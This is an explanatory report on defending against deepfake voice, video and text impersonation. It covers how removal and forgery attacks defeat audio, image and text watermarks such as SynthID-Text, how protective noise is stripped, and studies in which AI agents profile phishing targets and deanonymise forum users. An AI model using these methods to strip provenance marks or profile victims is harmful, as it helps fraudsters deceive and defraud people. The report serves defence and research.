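| Change of playback speed | 15 | 0 | 27 | 100 | 100 |
| Neural codec for general audio | 100 | 0 | 68 | 15 | 26 |
| Neural codec for speech | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 44 |
| Neural denoiser, mildest setting | 4 | 0 | 4 | 3 | 1 |

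Most of the methods survive conventional compression, including Opus, which many internet calls use. They do much worse with neural codecs, which compress speech by using a neural network to rebuild it from a compact description. Nothing requires the network to reproduce a signal too faint to hear. Denoisers, which are also neural networks, remove the watermark along with the noise. In both cases the speech remained intelligible and sounded like the same speaker. An attacker needs no knowledge of the watermark, and a codec could remove it even if nobody intended that.

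The figures may overstate the detectors' accuracy, because O'Reilly and colleagues set a separate threshold for each kind of processing. A detector in use has one threshold and no information about how a file has been processed.

Developers have since made progress against neural codecs. In *Latent Audio Watermarking for Robustness to Neural Codec Resynthesis* (2026), AudioSeal's detection rate fell from 100% after one pass through a neural codec to 11.2% after four. The paper's own method, DeltaMark, still detected 89.3%, but it raised more false alarms, and heavier compression made the hidden message unreadable before the mark itself became undetectable. *Cross-Codec Robustness in Speech Watermarking* (2026) reports promising results on codecs that were not used to train its detector, after training with two efficient recent ones. *NeuMark* (2026) was also more robust than older methods,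 but every system it compared had difficulty with speed changes, and one codec with extreme compression badly degraded the marks. A mark that survives existing codecs may therefore still fail on a new one.

### Marks in text

Impersonators also use text, for example when they pose as an executive asking for a payment. Text has no pixels to hide a signal in, so a text watermark hides it in the choice of words.

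A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing from several plausible candidates. Google's SynthID-Text draws a few candidates and gives each a score calculated from a secret key and the preceding tokens. It then runs the candidates through a knockout tournament, in which the higher score wins each round. The resulting text reads normally, but its tokens score higher on average than they would by chance. A detector with the key recalculates the scores and checks the average. Google uses the method in Gemini, and Anthropic has built a version into new Claude models since August 2026, which has drawn loud complaints from users.

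A text watermark needs long passages in which the model can choose among different words. Young and colleagues note that every text watermark performs worse on short texts, which is a serious handicap against a two-line message from someone posing as a boss. Code and short factual answers leave the model little choice of words. *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) reports that detection was close to chance when the open-source version of SynthID-Text was run on code. The study could not test the versions that Google and Anthropic run, because no public tool allowed it.

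SynthID-Text largely survives light editing, but paraphrasing can remove it. In *Probing Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text Watermark*, Jovanović, Gloaguen and Vechev (2024) used an ordinary paraphrasing model on texts of about 1,000 tokens. More than 90% of their attempts kept the meaning and escaped a detector set to a 0.1% false-alarm rate. *Vaporizer* (Ng, Ngo and Chattopadhyay, 2026) reports only 14% success for its best attack on the same watermark, but it used a much stricter test, counting an attack as successful only if the score fell below 0.5, roughly the average for unmarked text. A text can score well above that and still escape a practical detector, so the 90% figure is the better guide to what an impersonator would face. Omidi, Dong and Wang, in *Google's LLM Watermarking System is Vulnerable to Layer Inflation Attack*, show theoretically that detection by average score has its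 own weakness, and they exploit it to defeat the watermark.

### Marks on authentic media

An attacker can also add a mark to a genuine recording so that detectors classify it as synthetic. A politician could use this kind of forgery to disown a real video. Known methods include copying a mark from one picture to another and training a substitute model that imitates the watermark. *PGID* (2026), which reviews such attacks on images, notes that tying the mark to the picture's content makes forgery harder but leaves the mark open to removal.

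In text too, making a watermark harder to forge can make it easier to remove. Jovanović and colleagues forged two older text watermarks with success rates above 80%, but succeeded only 4% of the time against SynthID-Text, or 15% after collecting three times as many samples of marked text. Their forgeries also contained statistical clues that a second detector could pick up. SynthID-Text is harder to forge partly because it calculates its scores from a longer run of preceding tokens, so the pattern takes more examples to learn. But the longer run also means that changing one word disturbs the scores of the next few, which makes the mark easier to remove.

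A forger may not need to break a watermark to mislead people. The trivial AI edit that gives a real photograph a misleading manifest can also leave the tool's ordinary watermark in it, and a detector that reports only "AI watermark found" will be correct but misleading. Similarly, a letter that a person wrote and a model lightly corrected can carry the model's watermark. Young and colleagues describe another reversal attack, in which the attacker has a generator produce a near-copy of a real picture. Detectors correctly identify the copy as synthetic, and the attacker presents that result as evidence that the original is fake.

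Public detectors make watermarks easier to remove and forge, because attackers can use them to check whether an attempt has worked. Young and colleagues want extra safeguards, such as several watermarks or separate keys, before companies open their detectors to everyone. If only a few trusted organisations have access, though, the person who receives a suspicious clip cannot check it.

### The impossibility theorem of 2023

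Better engineering can make watermarks harder to remove, but only up to a point. *Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) defines a watermark as strong if no attacker with realistic computing power can remove it without significantly lowering the quality of the output. The paper proves that strong watermarks are impossible under two assumptions about the attacker.

The first is that the attacker can judge whether a changed output is still as good a response to the original prompt. The second is that the attacker can make small random changes that have a reasonable chance of preserving quality, and that a manageable number of these changes can lead from one good output to almost any other. If both hold, an efficient attacker can very probably produce an output without the watermark that is at least as good as the original.

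The proof assumes that the detector rarely flags unmarked content. Such a detector can count only a small share of all possible good outputs as marked, so an attacker who moves randomly among the good outputs will almost certainly end up outside that share. The attacker does not need the secret key or to know which watermark the provider uses, and can work with weaker models than the one under attack.

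Zhang and colleagues also tested the idea on three text watermarks. Average detection scores fell below the threshold for significance at the usual 5% level, and GPT-4, used as a judge, rated the original texts only slightly better. The same approach removed two image watermarks.

Whether the theorem applies in a given case depends mostly on the second assumption. If a prompt has only one good answer, the attacker has no alternative to switch to, but the provider also had no freedom to insert a mark. Under the theorem, the attacker may also change what the output says, provided that it remains an equally good response. Such changes matter little to an impersonator. A fraudster who wants a clip of a chief executive recommending a bogus fund can use any convincing version, and can judge by eye and ear whether it is convincing.

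Weaker watermarks that resist a specified set of changes, such as the 30 edits in Google's test, are still possible. They catch people who copy and paste, make deception take more work and help trace exact copies. The theorem does not cover forgery, cryptographic signatures or how much effort an attack takes in practice.

Susser and colleagues suggest another use for watermarks that tolerates errors in individual cases. They compare it to wastewater testing, which tracks a disease in a town without diagnosing anyone. A music service could use watermarks to estimate how much of its catalogue is synthetic, even if it missed some tracks. The same method would help a platform see whether marked political clips were increasing before an election, but a voter could not use it to check whether a particular clip was real.

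### Generators that anyone can run

All the attacks above start from a marked file, but an open-weight generator may never produce one, because marking is often done by separate software that the user can skip. The image generator Stable Diffusion XL, for example, comes with a watermarker, which Nemecek, He and colleagues (2026) disabled in *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* so that it would not interfere with their experiment.

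Building the mark into the model's parameters, as Stable Signature does, removes that easy option, but someone who can alter the parameters can still retrain or replace the part that makes the mark. A developer can therefore mark the output of users who do not object, but the method fails against those who have a reason to avoid it.

Publishing the watermarking software also gives anyone the encoder, which they can use to mark genuine photographs or to compare pictures before and after marking and learn how to attack the watermark. Gowal and colleagues conclude that watermarks are particularly easy to remove when the watermarking model is open, so defenders should focus on preventing false marks, for instance by choosing hidden messages that outsiders cannot guess.

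The absence of a watermark is very weak evidence that a recording is genuine. It means only that the detector found no mark it can read. The file may have come from a camera, an open-weight generator or a company that uses a different watermark, or someone may have removed the mark.

### Combining marks

Signed manifests are easy to strip and watermarks are imprecise, so engineers usually recommend using them together. The EU now expects providers to use two layers. In the most useful combination, the generator signs a manifest, stores a copy in a database and hides a reference number in the picture as a watermark. If a platform deletes the manifest, a checking tool can read the number from the pixels, fetch the stored copy and compare its hash with the file.

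Young and colleagues considered media that a company generates and signs in a secure data centre, with a manifest, a watermark and a fingerprint all linked to one another. They found 60 possible combinations of results, of which 20 justify what they call high confidence that the file is the one the provider signed and that nobody has changed the provider's statements about it. In these 20, either the attached manifest is valid and its hash matches the file, or the watermark leads to a stored manifest whose hash matches. They recommend that public tools consider showing only high-confidence results.

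In both cases the certainty comes from the hash. If a platform deletes the manifest but leaves the picture unchanged, the watermark leads back to the manifest and the hash still matches. If the platform also recompresses the picture, as many do, the hash no longer matches. The watermark may still lead to the right manifest, but the tool cannot rule out that somebody altered the picture in a way that matters. Under Microsoft's recommendation the public would see no result, even though the manifest is probably the right one. This is cautious, but it means the system will offer little for many pictures on social media.

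A fingerprint can help identify a generated picture after its watermark is gone. The company that generates the picture stores a compact description of it, and a near-copy that turns up later will have a similar description. Fingerprints are more prone than watermarks to false matches, because different pictures can have similar fingerprints, and false matches increase as the database grows. Young and colleagues would therefore reserve fingerprints for investigators who can compare the pictures by eye. Gowal and colleagues suggest accepting a watermark only if the picture also matches a stored fingerprint, which would expose a watermark copied onto an unrelated photograph. The company would have to store descriptions of its users' pictures, probably for a limited time because of the cost.

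These methods don't cover content from a generator that adds no marks and keeps no records. Young and colleagues also expect the most capable attackers, such as governments, to defeat all three even when companies implement them well.

### When the signature and the watermark disagree

Using a watermark and a signed manifest together creates a new problem if nobody compares them. In March 2026 Nemecek and colleagues generated 500 pictures with Stable Diffusion XL and marked them with Pixel Seal, a watermark from Meta. They then attached a manifest to each picture recording only that someone had edited it in a photo editor. The manifest was validly signed and the watermark was readable, so each passed its own check even though they implied contradictory histories.

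The researchers left out the field that identifies a picture as AI-generated, which the C2PA specification does not require signers to include, so they did not have to break any cryptography. When they uploaded an example to the public Content Credentials checking site, the site described it as edited and did not mention AI. Its only warning was that it did not recognise the certificate's issuer, because the researchers had made their own certificate. The warning would not have appeared with a certificate from a recognised issuer.

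The contradiction also persisted when the researchers compressed the pictures, cropped them or simulated a screenshot before signing. Pixel Seal hides 256 bits, and even in the worst case the detector correctly recovered 90% of them, well above the 75% threshold.

Nemecek and colleagues propose checking both marks and comparing the results. A picture should be flagged if it has a valid manifest that does not disclose AI but a watermark that indicates AI. This rule classified all 3,500 test files correctly, including 2,000 with contradictory marks. The perfect score reflects favourable conditions, because the researchers controlled both the marking and the checking and used a single robust watermark. A public tool would need access to many companies' detectors, some of which are private. The researchers also suggest that C2PA could require editing software to look for a watermark before it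 signs anything.

A comparison might even help with the signed photograph of a screen, if the displayed picture's watermark survived being photographed. Nemecek and colleagues tested simulated screenshots, which degrade a picture much less than photographing a monitor does.

If the impersonator removes the watermark before signing, the file has a valid signature and nothing to contradict it. Comparing the signature with the watermark cannot detect this, so Nemecek and colleagues consider it arguably more dangerous than a visible conflict between the two.

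On a live phone call, a watermark in the voice is the only one of these marks that could reach the listener. The phone or the network would have to check for every major voice-cloning company's watermark during the call, and it would still miss a caller who ran an open-weight model at home, because that audio would carry no watermark.

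## What data minimisation takes away from an impersonator

An impersonator who runs an open-weight model can leave out the watermark, but still needs a sample of the voice to copy. Data minimisation aims to withhold that sample and the personal details that go with it, whichever model the impersonator uses. It helps less when the impersonator needs only a little material.

### Where "three seconds" comes from

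Security companies often warn that three seconds of audio are enough to clone a voice. Trend Micro's *AI Voice Cloning* (2026) repeats the figure, says the company's own researchers confirmed it, and suggests the audio could come from a TikTok video or a voicemail greeting. The figure goes back to at least two publications from 2023, which tested different things.

In *Neural Codec Language Models are Zero-Shot Text to Speech Synthesizers*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023) presented VALL-E, a speech model that Microsoft had trained on 60,000 hours of English from more than 7,000 speakers. VALL-E converts a three-second recording into a sequence of codes, similar to the tokens in a language model. Given new text, it continues the sequence as if the same person were saying those words, and a decoder turns the codes back into sound. None of the speakers in the tests had appeared in the training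 data. Working from three-second samples, VALL-E produced clones that listeners rated 0.93 points closer to the target voice than those of the best earlier system on one set of recordings, and 0.11 points closer on another. The tests did not measure whether such a clone would convince a relative on the phone.

A more specific version of the claim, that three seconds of audio give an "85% match", comes from McAfee's *Beware the Artificial Impostor* (2023). Staff at McAfee, which sells identity protection, used a free tool to clone one colleague's voice from three to four seconds of audio. They estimated the match themselves, on a scale where 85% or more counted as high. The same publication includes a survey of 7,054 adults in seven countries, which asked about experiences and attitudes and did not test any clones, but its presence can make the figure look better supported than it is. One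 respondent in ten reported having been the target of an AI voice scam, and 53% said they shared their voice online at least once a week. *The Age of Sensorial Zero Trust* (2025) later described the 85% match from three seconds as the finding of an experiment.

### What more and better audio adds

Researchers usually score a clone with software that reduces each recording to a list of numbers describing the voice and calculates how closely two lists agree. A score of 1 means perfect agreement. Different programs give different scores to the same pair of recordings, so scores from different studies are not comparable.

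In *RSE-TTS*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) cloned the voices of 30 speakers from samples of different lengths and compared each clone with a separate real recording of the same person. The average score was 0.38 with about 3 seconds of audio, 0.45 with 6, 0.52 with 12 and 0.57 with 24. The model also used a summary of the speaker's voice that always came from the full 24 seconds, so a clone made from 3 seconds alone would probably score lower.

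In *Alania-2* (Saygili, Kaplaner and colleagues, 2026), a commercial Turkish system improved from 0.56 with a 5-second sample to between 0.64 and 0.67 with 20 to 30 seconds, though the test had only four speakers. Samples of a minute or more made the model garble its words. Other systems stop improving much sooner. *Adding Voice Cloning to Text-to-Audio-Video Models with a Single Zero-Initialised Layer* (2026) reports almost no gain beyond 4 seconds and a sharp drop below 2. In *MambaVoiceCloning* (2026), listeners' average similarity rating rose from 3.87 with 2 seconds to 4.02 with 6 seconds and then barely changed, with a margin of error of about 0.1 on each rating.

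The popular warning that a few seconds of speech can produce a recognisable clone is roughly right, but 20 or 30 seconds often produce a better one. Tang and Groh's listening test used clones made from clips averaging about 12 seconds, and some were much more convincing than others. For 26% of the pairs in which a clone followed a real recording of the same speaker, most listeners thought they were hearing two different people. An impersonator can discard such failures, and *ClearMask* (2025) considers an attacker who tries several cloning models and keeps the best result.

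Recording quality can matter as much as length. When Saygili and colleagues used the cleanest 20 seconds of a recording instead of the first 20, the score rose from 0.64 to 0.67. Background noise only 12 decibels quieter than the speech made their model skip 29% to 49% of the words. *When Fine-Tuning Fails and when it Generalises* (2026) found no consistent benefit from longer samples and concluded that clean, natural speech matters more, although joining short clips to make the long samples may have spoiled some of them. In *Zero-Shot TTS With Enhanced Audio Prompts* (2026), cleaning up bad recordings with software made the clones sound clearer but less like the speaker.

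With a minute or more of speech, an impersonator can also fine-tune the model, adjusting some of its parameters to suit one voice. Saygili and colleagues did this with one to five minutes of audio per speaker, and the average score rose from 0.66 to 0.77. The whole process took less than five minutes. Even with fine-tuning, extra audio did not always help. For one speaker, a version trained on 78 seconds scored higher than one trained on nearly ten minutes. An impersonator can therefore get most of what they need from two minutes of clear speech online, and deleting another hour of recordings will make little difference if those two minutes remain.

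### Removing recordings that are already public

Suppose a person has 20 public recordings and a 90% chance of removing each one. If the removals are independent, the chance of removing all 20 is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. On average this person removes 18 recordings, but they still have an 88% chance of leaving at least one for an impersonator to find. To have an even chance of removing everything, they would need about a 96.6% chance of removing each one. Someone who starts with three recordings has a 73% chance of removing them all at the original 90% rate.

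Removals are rarely independent, because deleting one account can remove dozens of recordings at once. Recordings on other people's accounts are harder to remove. If a person deletes the 15 of the 20 recordings that are on their own account, but has only an even chance of getting each of the other five taken down, the chance that none remains is 0.5⁵, or about 3%.

Many people appear in recordings that they did not post, such as a wedding speech uploaded by a cousin or an old training webinar on an employer's website. The person may not know that the recording exists, the uploader may refuse to remove it, and somebody may already have saved a copy. *ClearMask* also lists online meetings and phone calls as places where people expose their voices. Deleting recordings does not stop a fraudster who already has the person's number from ringing with a bogus delivery question and recording the reply.

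The calculation overstates the danger in one respect, because it treats every remaining recording as equally useful and equally easy to find. A clip with two seconds of speech over loud music is a poor sample, and one that doesn't name the speaker is hard to connect with a particular family. An impersonator working through a long list of possible victims may never come across either kind.

A lecturer with whole courses online is in much the same position as Biden and cannot realistically remove every recording. Minimisation can still protect such people's home addresses and the voices of their children.

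Distress calls are a harder case because the person whose voice the fraudster copies is usually not the one who loses money. A student who posts videos every day puts his parents at risk. They can ask him to stop, but they cannot take his videos down themselves.

### Protective noise

Some tools aim to let people publish recordings and pictures that machines cannot easily copy. AntiFake does this for speech by making small changes to a recording that people should hardly notice but that cause a cloning model to pick up the characteristics of a different voice. It calculates which changes make the clone least like the real speaker, within a limit on how audible they can be.

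An impersonator can try to remove the noise before cloning the voice. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *De-AntiFake* on AntiFake and two similar tools, using recordings of 25 speakers and up to six cloning systems. With untouched recordings, 739 of 750 clones passed at least one speaker-verification program, software that decides whether two recordings come from the same person. The table shows how many clones passed one such program when the recordings carried protective noise.

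| Tool | Noise left in place | Noise removed with the best earlier method | Noise removed with Fan and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| AntiFake | 16% | 45% | 76% |
| AttackVC | 11% | 78% | 86% |
| VoiceGuard | 4% | 71% | 83% |

The method for removing the protective noise has two stages. First, a diffusion model adds random noise to the recording and then removes it, along with much of the protective noise. This blurs the voice, so a second model restores the detail. It uses the sequence of speech sounds as a guide, because the protective noise disguises the speaker but leaves the words largely intact. In a test with 20 listeners, clones made from the cleaned recordings sounded more like the real speakers than clones made from the protected ones.

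Fan and colleagues then gave the defender every advantage, including full knowledge of the cleaning method, and designed the noise to withstand it. More than 80% of the clones still passed. An impersonator can also try to get past AntiFake without any cleaning, by switching to another cloning system. AntiFake could not use the inner workings of two of the six systems when calculating the noise, and over 40% of the clones from those two passed.

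Making the noise audible does not solve the problem either. *SceneGuard* (2025) adds background sounds that suit the setting of the recording. In tests that cloned voices directly from short samples, these sounds reduced the share of clones above the paper's success threshold from 20.0% to 13.3%.

Glaze and Nightshade, the best-known tools for pictures, protect artists' work from image generators. They are not designed to prevent impersonation, but they rely on the same kind of hidden change. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) describes LightShed, a 2025 method that learns to reconstruct the protective pattern and subtract it. LightShed worked on several families of protection, including patterns like those of Glaze and Nightshade. According to *GLEAN* (2024), Glaze's developers had already released a more resistant version in response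 to earlier removal methods.

Developers cannot update a protected recording that an impersonator has already downloaded, so the impersonator can keep it until a better method of removing the noise appears. The noise also does not protect recordings that the person published before using the tool, and one unprotected recording may be enough to clone the voice. *Silence-the-Mimic* (2026) speeds up the calculation of the noise, but it assumes that the attacker cannot record the person directly. For now, protective noise may stop somebody who pastes a clip straight into a cloning service. Fan and colleagues worry that it gives users a false sense of security, and their results support that concern.

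### What an automatic search finds out about a person

A fraudster who has cloned a young man's voice from a video still has to identify his mother and find her phone number before making a distress call. It also helps to know that he is travelling that week. Collecting such facts about one family used to take a person much of an hour.

In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), Heiding, Lermen and colleagues automated the search. They recruited 101 people, mainly through universities, and told them to expect targeted marketing emails. They then sent each person one of four kinds of phishing email and recorded who clicked the link.

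| Email | What it drew on | Clicked the link |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary spam, adapted to get past filters | A connection with a university | 12% |
| One message by human experts, sent to the whole group | Recipients were students or researchers | 54% |
| Individual messages by an AI model | An automatic profile of each recipient | 54% |
| Individual messages by an AI model, with human corrections | An automatic profile of each recipient | 56% |

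To build a profile, an AI agent searched the web for the person's projects, interests and colleagues, usually stopping after two to five sources. In 88% of cases it found accurate and useful information. In 8% it found the right person but little of use, and in 4% it profiled somebody else. The participants had made the search easier by giving their affiliation and field when they signed up. When the researchers did the same work by hand for four people, finding the information and writing the email took about 34 minutes per person. The automated version cost about four cents per email, using models that are now two years old.

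The experts' single message, which assumed only that the recipient was a student or researcher, did as well as the messages based on detailed profiles. It is therefore unclear whether hiding the participants' projects and colleagues would have protected them. However, each group had only about 25 members, so one click changed a group's result by four percentage points, and the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit from the profiles.

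Some evidence suggests that such a benefit exists. About 40% of the people in the AI groups who explained their response said the personal content had made them trust the message, compared with about 20% for the experts' message. Heiding and colleagues also expect a general message like the experts' to do badly with a more varied audience. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) cites several earlier studies in which personalised phishing generally worked better than untargeted phishing. In its own experiment, participants reported how suspicious they found emails based on public social-media data, because sending the emails to the people they described would have raised ethical problems.

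Heiding and colleagues' experiment used invented researchers as senders. It therefore measured how cheaply software can tailor a message to its recipient, which is only part of what someone impersonating a real son or employer has to do.

### Removing details from data brokers

Many of the details useful to an impersonator are for sale. Data brokers collect and sell information about people they have no direct dealings with. Some run people-search sites, where anyone can look up a person's address, phone numbers and likely relatives.

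In 2024 Consumer Reports, an American consumer organisation, worked with the digital-safety organisation Tall Poppy to test seven companies that offer to remove people from people-search sites (*Data Defense*). They looked for 32 volunteers in California and New York on 13 of these sites. *People-Search Site Removal Services Largely Ineffective* (Schneier, 2024) quotes the results. The 28 volunteers who used a removal service had 332 listings between them at the start, or about 12 each. After four months, all 28 were still listed somewhere.

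Slashdot's *Paying To Be Removed From People-Search is 'Largely Ineffective,' Says Study* (2024) reports that the paid services removed 35% of the listings over four months, which would leave each volunteer with about eight. Opting out by hand removed 70% within a week, but only four volunteers tested that method. The researchers did not consider the results statistically significant or nationally representative, according to *Evaluating People-Search Site Removal Services* (2024). One of the *Consumer Reports* researchers later wrote on a privacy forum that deleted listings eventually reappear, although most had stayed deleted during the period they observed.

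As with voice recordings, an impersonator who wants a mother's phone number needs only one site that still lists it. A person who removes 70% of 13 listings still has about four left.

California made the process much easier on 1 January 2026, when its privacy regulator, CalPrivacy, opened the Delete Request and Opt-out Platform (DROP). Residents can use it to ask every registered data broker to delete their information with a single request. CalPrivacy's *DROP Data Broker Deletions, How Do They Work?* (2026) explains that the platform stores hashes of the details a resident enters, so it doesn't have to share the details themselves. Since 1 August, brokers have had to download these hashes, compare them with their own records and delete any matching information within 45 days. A hash matches only if the underlying detail is the same, so a broker's record under an email address the resident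 forgot to enter may not be deleted.

CalPrivacy's *Privacy Momentum Builds* (2026) reports more than 300,000 sign-ups by 2 June, and MLex's *Over 500,000 Californians seek to delete personal information from data brokers* (2026) reports more than 500,000 by 25 August. That is a little over 1% of the state's population, but a large change for the industry. Bloomberg Government's *Most California Data Brokers Saw Few Privacy Opt-Out Requests* found that about a quarter of the registered brokers had reported receiving no deletion requests from Californians, although residents already had the right to make them.

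The law leaves several gaps. Brokers can keep information that the government makes public, according to JD Supra's *California’s Deletion Request and Opt-Out Platform (DROP) is Live*. If a request matches several people in a broker's records, the broker may stop selling the information instead of deleting it. JD Supra's *Getting Ready to Use the DROP* predicts that some brokers will find no match for many requests because they use their own identifiers for people. The platform also cannot delete copies of the data that criminals already have.

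A sign-up is only a request, so these numbers do not show how much information has been deleted. Manatt's *California’s First-of-Its-Kind Data Deletion Platform Goes Live* (2026) reports that CalPrivacy planned to review what brokers did in the first 90 days, which ended in late October. Brokers have a strong financial reason to comply: in an example from Barnes & Thornburg's *California's DROP Enforcement Phase Is Live* (2026), a broker that failed to delete the records of 5,000 people for 45 days could face $45 million in penalties, or $200 per person per day. Even so, Cybersecurity Law Report's *Steps to Address California’s Intricate DROP Mandates As Data Broker Cases Grow* mentions an industry letter with a request that the regulator limit enforcement in the first year. It also reports a new law that shortens the 45-day cycle to 30 days.

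### Posts under another name

People who post under a pseudonym minimise data differently. They share details of their lives but withhold their names. This used to work fairly well because connecting those details to a name took a skilled investigator many hours.

Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tested whether AI models could work out who was behind an online account. They chose 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn profiles. After removing names, links and other direct identifiers, they gave an AI agent a summary of what each user had written and let it search the web. The agent identified 226 of the users (67%) and named the wrong person 25 times. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

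In a larger test, researchers used a series of models to try to match 987 LinkedIn profiles with the right accounts among about 89,000 on Hacker News. When they limited the system to high-confidence answers, 99% of which were correct, it found 45% of the matches. An older statistical method found 0.1%. Lermen and colleagues warn that these users were probably easier to identify than most, since people who link their accounts publicly may never have tried to be anonymous. Someone who carefully keeps two identities apart should be harder to match.

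Another of their experiments offers the clearest support for sharing less. The researchers took Reddit users who discussed films in several communities and split each user's posts into two accounts, one for the largest community and one for the others. They tried to match the accounts using only what the users had written about films. At a setting where 90% of its answers were correct, the system found 3% of the matches when both accounts mentioned just one film in common, and 48% when they had ten or more in common.

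Withholding some personal details can help even if others remain public, because each additional detail makes a person easier to identify. Withholding voice recordings helps less once a good one is public, because that single recording supplies most of what a cloning model can use.

### The case for publishing less

The main attraction of minimisation is that a person can decide not to post a video without waiting for a camera maker to add signatures or an AI company to add watermarks. This independence applies only to what the person has not yet published. Removing material that others hold requires their cooperation or a law that compels it.

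Missing details also make it harder to choose a target. Software that builds profiles for a few cents each lets a fraudster search thousands of families and call those for whom it finds a voice sample, a relative and a phone number. If one of the three is missing, somebody has to look for it by hand. A fraudster may spend half an hour doing that for a company's finance director, but seldom for an ordinary household. The fraudster may instead call the next family on the list, in which case the careful household is safer but the total amount of fraud stays about the same. The total would fall only if so many people became hard to find that searching was no longer profitable.

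Less exposure also protects people from harms that involve no generated media. A stalker can use the same address that helps a fraudster, and someone leaving a violent partner has good reason to remove it regardless of voice cloning. These benefits could justify a DROP request, which takes less than ten minutes, even if it had no effect on impersonation. They are a weaker argument for giving up public conversation altogether. Lermen and colleagues point out that the posts that expose people also make online communities valuable. People give up much less by restricting family videos to friends, and doing so still removes an easy source of voice samples.

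There is reasonably good evidence that removing personal data reduces exposure. Consumer Reports counted listings before and after removal and found that opting out by hand clearly reduced them. Evidence that this also reduces impersonation is missing. None of these studies checked whether fewer of the people who had reduced their exposure, or fewer of their relatives, received a call in a cloned voice. Metaverse Law's *CalPrivacy's Data Broker Enforcement Strike Force Updates and Enforcement Actions* quotes CalPrivacy telling Californians that information held by brokers can put them at greater risk of "identity theft, fraud, or AI impersonations". That is plausible, but it is an inference from how such fraud works.

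Comparing people who signed up for DROP with people who did not would be misleading, because those who sign up are probably more careful in other ways too. A fair test would offer help with removal to a randomly chosen group and compare it with another group that received no help. If 1% of people receive an impersonation attempt in a year and removal halves that rate, the trial would need about 4,700 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, far fewer than the 500,000 who have already signed up in California. Without evidence from such a trial, a family that has deleted its videos still needs some other protection against a faked call from a frightened relative, such as agreeing on a code word or hanging up and calling back.

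## Verifying who is on a live call or message

Someone who answers a call from a frightened relative or an impatient boss has to judge whether the caller is genuine during the call. Watermarks and signatures on files seldom help with that. Phone networks compress speech, and carriers may convert it between formats; either step can remove a faint watermark. *Secure and Efficient Out-of-band Call Metadata Transmission* (Adei, Madathil and colleagues, 2025) describes even encrypting speech inside an ordinary phone call as an open challenge, because the encrypted speech must survive the same lossy compression. An intact watermark would help only if the caller had used a tool that adds one and the phone checked for it. C2PA's standard does cover live video streams, but people joining a video meeting don't expect a colleague's video to be signed.

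That leaves checks on the channel through which the call arrives, and checks that the people on the call make themselves.

### The Arup fraud

In mid-January 2024, a finance employee in Arup's Hong Kong office received a message that seemed to come from the firm's chief financial officer in Britain. The sender wrote that the company had to carry out a secret transaction, as Kong reported in *‘Everyone looked real’*. According to Fortune (2024), the employee had suspicions at first but put them aside.

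The employee then joined a video conference with fake versions of the chief financial officer and other staff, four to six of them according to The Standard's *HKs first deepfake video conference scam involving HK200 million*. Hong Kong Free Press' *Multinational loses HK$200 million to deepfake video conference scam* (2024) quotes a police officer saying that the fraudsters had found YouTube video and audio of the people they impersonated. The fullest official account is the Hong Kong government's *LCQ9*, a written answer to the city's legislature from June 2024. It explains that the fraudsters had made the video in advance, so the employee never interacted with anyone on the call. The false finance chief gave instructions, found a pretext to end the meeting, and sent further instructions by instant message.

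The employee made 15 transfers totalling HK$200 million (about US$25.6 million) to five local bank accounts. The fraud was discovered only after contact with headquarters, according to Computing's *Deepfake fraud costs engineering giant Arup £20m*. Rob Greig, Arup's chief information officer, called it "technology-enhanced social engineering" in the World Economic Forum's *‘This happens more frequently than people realize’* (2025). The fraudsters had not broken into any of Arup's systems, so security software had no intrusion to detect.

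Data minimisation could have done little here, because senior executives of a firm with 18,000 employees appear in public videos as part of the job. A watermark would have required a generator that adds one and meeting software that checks for it. Greig later used open-source software to make a live fake of himself in about 45 minutes, though he did not find it very convincing. According to VentureBeat, the only verification on a video call is whether the face looks familiar. Signed video would have helped only if Arup's staff had already come to expect it.

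Ordinary precautions were more likely to work. After the first message, the employee could have called the chief financial officer on a number from the company directory. During the meeting, almost any question would have exposed a recording. The Hong Kong police advise people to question a caller and ask them to turn their head, although a good live fake might pass both tests. Before any money moved, a second person who had not attended the meeting could have asked why a secret transaction needed five bank accounts. Even a call to headquarters after the first transfer would have saved most of the money (93% if all 15 transfers were the same size).

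### How a carrier signs a call

The longest large trial of signed origin as a defence against impersonation has taken place on the phone network. SS7, the signalling system many older networks still use to set up calls, dates from the 1970s and has no built-in check on the calling number, because its designers assumed that only trustworthy carriers would connect to it. Fraudsters can therefore make a bank's number appear on a victim's screen, a practice known as caller-ID spoofing. In 2019 the US Congress passed a law requiring carriers to adopt a call-signing system called STIR/SHAKEN, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecoms regulator, enforced it from 30 June 2021. Canada and France have similar mandates.

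When a bank rings a customer, the bank's carrier grades the call from A to C based on what it knows about the caller and the number. It puts the grade, the number and its own name into a short token and signs the token with its private key. The token travels with the message that sets up the call, and each carrier on the route should pass it along. The last carrier looks up the matching public key and checks the signature, which does not cover any of the speech. It can use the result when deciding whether to block the call or label it as likely spam.

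The grades, called attestation levels, are the carrier's assertions about its customer. The FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026) sets out the criteria.

| Level | What the signing carrier asserts | Typical case |
|---|---|---|
| A (full) | It put the call on the network, can identify the customer, and has verified the customer's link to the number | A customer calling from a number that this carrier assigned |
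| B (partial) | It put the call on the network and can identify the customer, but has not verified the link to the number | A company that makes calls through one carrier with numbers from another |
| C (gateway) | It received the call at this point in the network, and asserts nothing about the caller or the number | A call arriving from abroad |

As with C2PA, the checker relies on a list of 11 approved certificate issuers and on the signer's honesty. According to *Spoofing Against Spoofing* (2023), the weakness is that the signature authenticates the carrier, but the caller ID rests on the carrier's "word of mouth".

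### How many calls arrive signed

TransNexus, which sells call-signing and robocall-prevention software, publishes monthly figures on the calls its customers receive from other carriers. Its *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from September 2025* (2025) reports that only 38.0% of these calls arrived with a signature, the lowest share in 18 months. The share has since risen, according to its *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from December 2025* and *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026).

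| Month | Any signature | Level A | Level B | Level C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 44.4% | 30.1% | 3.3% | 8.3% |
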